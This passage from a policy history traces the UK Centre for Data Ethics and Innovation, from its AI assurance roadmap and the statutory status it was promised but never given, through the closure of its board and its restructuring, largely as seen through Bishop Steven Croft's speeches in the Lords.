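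Croft asked whether the UK had the right balance between personal privacy and the public good, whether the pandemic was shifting it, and how the new National Data Strategy dealt with it. Kind rejected the choice between privacy and the public good and said the real imbalance was with private gain. Taylor replied that technology could reduce the trade-off but never eliminate it. The exchange gives no indication of Croft's view of assurance.

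The Centre published three blog posts on assurance while Croft was still on the board:

- CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), on 15 April, argued that the people who have to check AI systems often lack the information or expertise to do it.
- CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), on 16 April, considered how the needs of developers, buyers, users and regulators might conflict.
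- CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), on 17 April, dealt with the different kinds of assurance and how standards could support them.

After the founding board's last meeting on 20 May, the Centre published its two-year review on 5 July. *Centre for Data, Ethics and Innovation publishes two-year review*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists assurance among the Centre's three priorities for the next year. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) followed on 8 December, with a guide to assurance methods.

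The roadmap was the Centre's plan to give the UK, within five years, a thriving and potentially multibillion-pound industry of firms that check AI systems. It set six priorities: more demand for assurance, a competitive market to supply it, common standards, a trusted profession, regulators who set requirements that firms can check, and closer links with independent researchers. The Centre compared the industry with cyber security, which employed 43,000 people in the UK in 2019.

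A weakness of a market like this is that a company paying for its own audit wants to pass. The Centre knew this and proposed accreditation to "check the checkers", though it thought it was too early to say what form that should take. Assurance also needs a standard to check against. In the earlier example, one auditor could truthfully certify that the employer selects 40% of each group, and another that a rival employer selects every qualified applicant, but a rejected applicant couldn't learn from either certificate whether the rule was fair.

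The Centre was still working on the plan in December 2022, when it published *From Roadmap to Reality*, on industry's views of assurance. It later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. DSIT continued the policy in September 2025 with a new roadmap for third-party AI assurance, in which the quality of the firms doing the checking was still a problem to solve.

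## The Centre's independence and what Croft said about it

The Centre never became the independent statutory body that ministers had promised. Croft complained about this in the Lords in July 2023, seven weeks before the government closed the Centre's advisory board.

### What ministers promised in 2018

In its June 2018 consultation, the UK government said it would seek to put the Centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible", and called this critical to its long-term capacity, independence and authority. In its November response to the consultation, the government said the Centre would first operate in an interim, "pre-statutory" form, so that ministers could find out which functions were useful before writing them into law. Most respondents who discussed the question had also wanted a trial period. A few worried that another statutory body would cause confusion, and there was little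 agreement on what powers the Centre should have.

The government still called a statute "the most effective way to secure its long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness". It also promised that the Centre would report every year to the Secretary of State, who would lay the report before Parliament.

The Centre had only been promised a statutory footing, but *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018), a trade report from the Society for Computers and Law, wrongly described it as already "on a statutory footing".

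Margot James, the digital minister, repeated the promise in the Commons on 20 November. In the debate on the government's statement, Labour's Liam Byrne objected that the country would now have 13 regulators and advisers with some oversight of the internet, and that this one had no statutory basis for its independence or its focus. James replied that the Centre would get one as soon as there was parliamentary time for a bill, and that she intended it to be "totally independent of the Government in due course". Another Labour MP, Daniel Zeichner, asked whether the Centre would answer to the government or to Parliament. James replied only to a separate point he had made about private companies.

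When peers returned to the subject the next day, Lord Stevenson, for Labour, said the Centre had grown out of amendments his side had proposed to the Data Protection Bill. Their model was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the independent regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research. In his reply to the UK government statement, he worried that ministers would judge the success of a body whose whole benefit was supposed to be its independence from them.

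Lord Ashton, answering for the UK government, said the Centre would be accountable to the Secretary of State, who would agree its work plan. After that, "what the centre says will not be up to him". Ashton thought the comparison with the fertility regulator was imperfect, because Parliament had been able to debate much of that science before anyone used it, while AI was already in use. He confirmed that the Centre had no specific powers to demand information, but said the government could look at this again when it legislated. The Centre had £9 million for three years.

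The Centre's independence was limited because the minister had a say over what it investigated, but it was free to reach its own conclusions. It used this freedom in its targeting review, for example, which called for compulsory advert archives that ministers then declined to require. But a body that needs a minister's agreement to its work plan will struggle to investigate anything the minister would rather avoid.

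### How the promise lapsed

The promise got outside support on 10 February 2020 from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) endorsed making the Centre an independent statutory body. Rather than a new AI regulator, the committee wanted existing regulators to adapt, with the Centre looking for gaps between them and advising on how to fill them. It also told the government to clarify the Centre's overall purpose quickly, before legislating.

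DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) came out on 19 May 2021, fifteen months after the committee's report and the day before the founding board's last meeting. The department had consulted in late 2020 on three future functions for the Centre: monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions. It had also asked whether statutory status would help. On gaps in regulation, the department pointed to a new forum set up by the competition, data protection and communications regulators, which was taking on part of the role the committee had intended for the Centre.

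The board had discussed the question in January. According to the CDEI minutes, the Secretary of State, Oliver Dowden, opened the meeting by praising the Centre's work, and members urged him to keep funding it. After he left, consultants presented their early findings on the Centre's future. A survey had found that people who dealt with the Centre thought its work was good but were unsure of its status. Some board members then argued for a statutory body, "perhaps answerable to parliament", because this would give the Centre permanence and authority. Croft was at the meeting and may have been one of them, but the minutes don't name them.

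By 20 May the staff were describing a closer relationship with DCMS. The CDEI minutes record no further discussion of a statute. Members asked for a concise account of the Centre's first years in its two-year review, which staff planned to publish alongside the government's replies on targeting and bias. Members also stressed that good relationships across Whitehall were important.

Roger Taylor's other job, as chair of the exams regulator Ofqual, had meanwhile become awkward. According to his official biography, *Roger Taylor*, he held it until December 2020 and chaired the Centre from July 2018, so the two roles overlapped for more than two years. In the summer of 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had estimated for cancelled exams, and the government abandoned the results after protests. The dispute led Taylor to step back from the final changes to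 the Centre's bias review. It can't have helped the Centre's reputation for independence, but there is no good evidence that it affected the decision about a statute.

Taylor (2021) gave a different account of what had gone wrong. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor, outgoing Chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, he wrote that the UK had "lost ground" since 2019, as support grew elsewhere for new AI laws and regulators. He still wanted regulators in each sector to lead, with a central expert body to support and co-ordinate them, and he didn't ask for a statute. He mostly advised the next board to get things done with partners, arguing that policy in this field means nothing until somebody implements it.

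On 10 September 2021 the government dropped the plan. In a written statement, the minister John Whittingdale gave the Centre the primary role of "operationalising" government policy on data and AI, or putting it into practice. An internal review had persuaded him that organisations needed more active help to use data responsibly, and the Centre was already running pilots in areas such as transport, recruitment and social care. He wrote that its status as an expert committee was "adequate" for this work. Ministers were not planning to put the Centre on a statutory footing "at this time", and it would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS.

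This makes sense for a team that carries out government policy, which doesn't need protection from the government. But in 2018 ministers had promised independence to a body that would advise them, and the 2021 decision avoided that promise by changing the Centre's job. The decision also confirmed Lord Stevenson's worry, because the department itself had reviewed the Centre.

The new board had less to decide. Its terms of reference, published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021), excluded responsibility for the Centre's budget, its existence and the final approval of its publications. Disputes that staff and the board couldn't resolve went to a senior DCMS official and then, if necessary, to the Secretary of State.

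### Croft's remarks from 2021 to 2023

Croft raised independent scrutiny on 10 May 2021, while ministers were still deciding what to do with the Centre. He was speaking to the all-party parliamentary group on AI about the government's planned National AI Strategy. The Diocese of Oxford's *Keeping ethics at the centre of the national AI Strategy* gives the text, in which he warned of three myths:

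1. Ethics and innovation are alternatives.
2. The ethical work is finished once the rhetoric is right.
3. Ethics can be adequate "without external and independent scrutiny".

Croft thought the early rhetoric on the strategy was good and wanted to see it carried through in "the detail, governance and budgets". He didn't apply the third myth to the Centre or mention a statute. As a board member who had heard the January discussion, he was probably thinking of the Centre, but this is a guess.

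A year later, on 25 May 2022, Croft had left the board and could speak more freely. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022) records his speech that day in a Lords debate on the follow-up to the 2018 AI report. He wanted someone to test public and private algorithms for bias and transparency. He thought each field needed its own approach, but that the government had a key role in co-ordinating them. He agreed with Lord Clement-Jones that "we do not yet have that robust co-ordinating body".

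The Centre still existed, with a new board and a staff. Croft included it in his praise for the previous five years' work on the ethics of AI, but he evidently didn't think it was doing the co-ordinating. Lord Parkinson, the minister, replied that a White Paper later that year would look at how to co-ordinate regulators. The White Paper came out in March 2023.

Croft made his most direct criticism on 24 July 2023, in a debate on advanced AI. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on development of advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that risk assessment and regulation must be based on ethics, and that engineers shouldn't work out the ethics alone. The government had set up the Centre to explore such questions. He said it "began well but was never established on an independent legal footing", and that it seemed to have moved ever further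 from the centre of the government's thinking.

He said people had hoped the Centre would give an authoritative overview of innovation in each sector, have "a co-ordinating and oversight role", and bring together public engagement, civil society, good governance and technology.

Most of this was close to the Centre's original remit, except for oversight, because the Centre could only advise. Croft remembered the Centre as a slightly stronger body than ministers had ever offered, although a later Act could have given it an oversight role.

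Croft asked what the government planned for the Centre and how it would involve civil society in AI regulation and in that autumn's international summit. He also asked ministers to commit to the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious risk of harm justifies restraint even before the evidence is complete.

Viscount Camrose, the minister, said that more than 300 people, including some from civil society organisations and trade unions, had attended round tables and workshops on the White Paper. He tried to reassure Croft by adding that ministers continued to work with "our colleagues across government", including the Centre. That probably didn't reassure him much, because his complaint was that the Centre had never become independent of the government.

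### The closure of the advisory board

The advisory board met for the last time on 5 September 2023, and the government closed it on 9 September. Whittingdale, who had announced the new board two years earlier, came to thank the members. According to the CDEI minutes, they told him they were worried about how the Centre's work would be supported "amidst competing priorities on AI". They had already warned staff that the coming AI Safety Summit and a new taskforce on the most advanced AI might take people away from work on algorithmic transparency.

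The Record broke the news in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, told the outlet that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it. Another member, who spoke anonymously, had assumed the board would continue until officials told members around August that they were winding it up. Officials would instead consult individual experts from a pool when a project needed them. This member thought the board's range of backgrounds had helped make the Centre independent, and noted that the board had published minutes and its members had gone through the normal public appointments process.

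A former senior official at the Centre blamed ministers' lack of interest. By then the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and "they weren't invested in what we were doing". The official said staff had at first assumed that the Centre would get a statute or at least move to arm's length from the department.

The department replied that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and was now drawing on a broader group of experts without a formal board. The board closed one day short of two years after it was announced, which supports the claim of a fixed term and makes "sacks" too strong a word. But the terms of reference allowed a one-year extension, so ministers could have kept the board for another year.

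The members were kinder in public. In the Centre's blog post *Championing responsible innovation* (26 September 2023), Lawrence praised the staff for turning a wide range of advice into practical policy. Marion Oswald, another member, called the Centre an expert and perhaps unique "critical friend" inside government. She hoped it would keep its distinct identity "despite the disbanding of the Advisory Board".

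Croft asked the government in writing about the board's status and the Centre's future. Camrose replied on 17 October, repeating the point about fixed terms and saying the Centre would now use "a broader pool of expertise from across" DSIT, the new department it had joined that year (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). Read literally, this meant replacing outside advisers with civil servants. The department's statement to The Record had at least mentioned former board members.

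### Where the Centre's work went

The Centre kept its name for another five months. On 6 February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name chosen "to more accurately reflect its mission", according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024). It now described itself as a directorate that helped others to adopt AI responsibly. The new name dropped the word "ethics", which was reasonable given what ministers had asked the Centre to do since 2021.

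In January 2025 DSIT split the unit up. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explained that specialists would work better close to the teams driving AI adoption. Eighteen months later a new Prime Minister broke up DSIT too. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) set out the changes on 22 July. Computer Weekly reported that the Government Digital Service and digital inclusion would go to a revived DCMS.

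| The Centre's former work | From January 2025 | After the July 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency, privacy technology | Government Digital Service, in DSIT | Government Digital Service, in DCMS |
| AI assurance | AI Opportunities Unit, in DSIT | Unconfirmed |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team, in DSIT | Digital inclusion, in DCMS |

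Much of the Centre's old work was therefore returning to the department where it had started. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, responsibility for AI strategy would go to the Cabinet Office, so the assurance work may have gone there too.

The Centre has no direct successor in 2026. The nearest thing to its board is a panel that advises the Government Digital Service, with an independent chair and 14 outside members. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists "constructive challenge and scrutiny" among the panel's goals. The panel first met on 2 March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026) records that the panel spent much of its second meeting, in June, on how openly the government uses AI, including the transparency standard the Centre helped to design. But ministers attend the panel's meetings, and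 its main subject, the government's own AI products, is much narrower than the Centre's original remit.

### Would a statute have helped?

A statute would mainly have protected the Centre's existence. Between 2021 and 2025 the government changed the Centre's purpose, closed its board, renamed it and split it up, without needing an Act of Parliament. If an Act had created the Centre and defined its functions, ministers would probably have had to ask Parliament to change the law, and to defend their reasons there.

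An Act could also have let the Centre choose its own subjects, demand information from companies and report directly to Parliament. These powers would have been useful in practice, because the Centre had wanted facts about smart speakers that only the manufacturers could supply, and it waited seventeen months for a reply on targeting.

But no statute could have made ministers take the Centre's advice, and they could still have underfunded it. The former official's main complaint was that ministers had lost interest, and they can ignore an independent body just as easily, perhaps more easily, since they don't have to work with it every day.

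The transparency standard is the best argument for having a unit inside a department. Ministers decided to make the standard compulsory for central departments when the Centre had no outside board. Staff inside government also got work that no independent critic would be offered. In September 2023, for example, they were drafting the government's reply to a Lords inquiry into large language models and designing a £1 million annual prize for AI.

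That kind of access has a drawback, because a department can move its staff to whatever is urgent. The board feared this before the AI summit. Being inside the department didn't always bring influence either. The anonymous board member told The Record they were "surprised and disappointed" that the White Paper, which came from the Centre's own department, hadn't promoted the standard.

The unit inside the department was probably the better choice for getting public bodies to change how they work, and for some of the co-ordination Croft wanted. It was a poor choice for oversight. Civil servants can persuade a department to publish a form about its algorithm, but they can't easily tell the public that the algorithm is unfair or that the minister was wrong to buy it. The government could have had both a delivery team in the department and a small statutory body outside it. Instead, it dropped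 the plan for a statute when it gave the Centre a new job.

The problem came up again in July 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had sat with Croft on the Lords AI committee, objected that the office taking over the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, would also promote the use of technology across government. In *Digital and Technology Policy*, he thought nobody would trust a group that both tested the technology and supplied it.

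### Croft's last speech in the Lords

Croft gave his last speech in the same debate, which Baroness Kidron had called to discuss digital policy and national sovereignty. It took place on Thursday 23 July 2026, the date listed by Lords Whips (2026) and the House of Lords Library (2026). The Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop Steven urged governments to regulate artificial intelligence* gives the date as 24 July, which seems to be a mistake because the diocese's transcript refers to "last Thursday".

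According to the Diocese of Oxford's transcript, *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*, Croft said that AI was developing too fast for public trust to grow, for new jobs to replace old ones or for governments to build up their expertise. He didn't think this was inevitable, and said the pressure was almost entirely commercial because investors had put in huge sums and wanted massive returns quickly. "We can identify the accelerators", he said, "but where are the brakes on AI development globally?"

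Croft thought only individual nations asserting their sovereignty, or nations acting together, could slow development. He asked what the government was doing to show its "willingness to slow development to a manageable pace" and to bring other countries into a coalition to do the same.

In November 2018 he had told the House that the risks from artificial general intelligence were at least a generation away. He now spoke of a race to build it, and said that every example of scenario planning he had read identified growing existential risk. He used "existential" broadly, for risks to mental health, truth and community as well as to the international order. He now wanted governments to slow the technology down, whereas in 2018 he had mainly wanted good practice.

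Lord Clement-Jones praised Croft as an "influential and instrumental voice" on AI. Croft thanked his colleagues on the AI and climate committees, his researcher Simon Cross and the Church's parliamentary staff, but did not mention the Centre.
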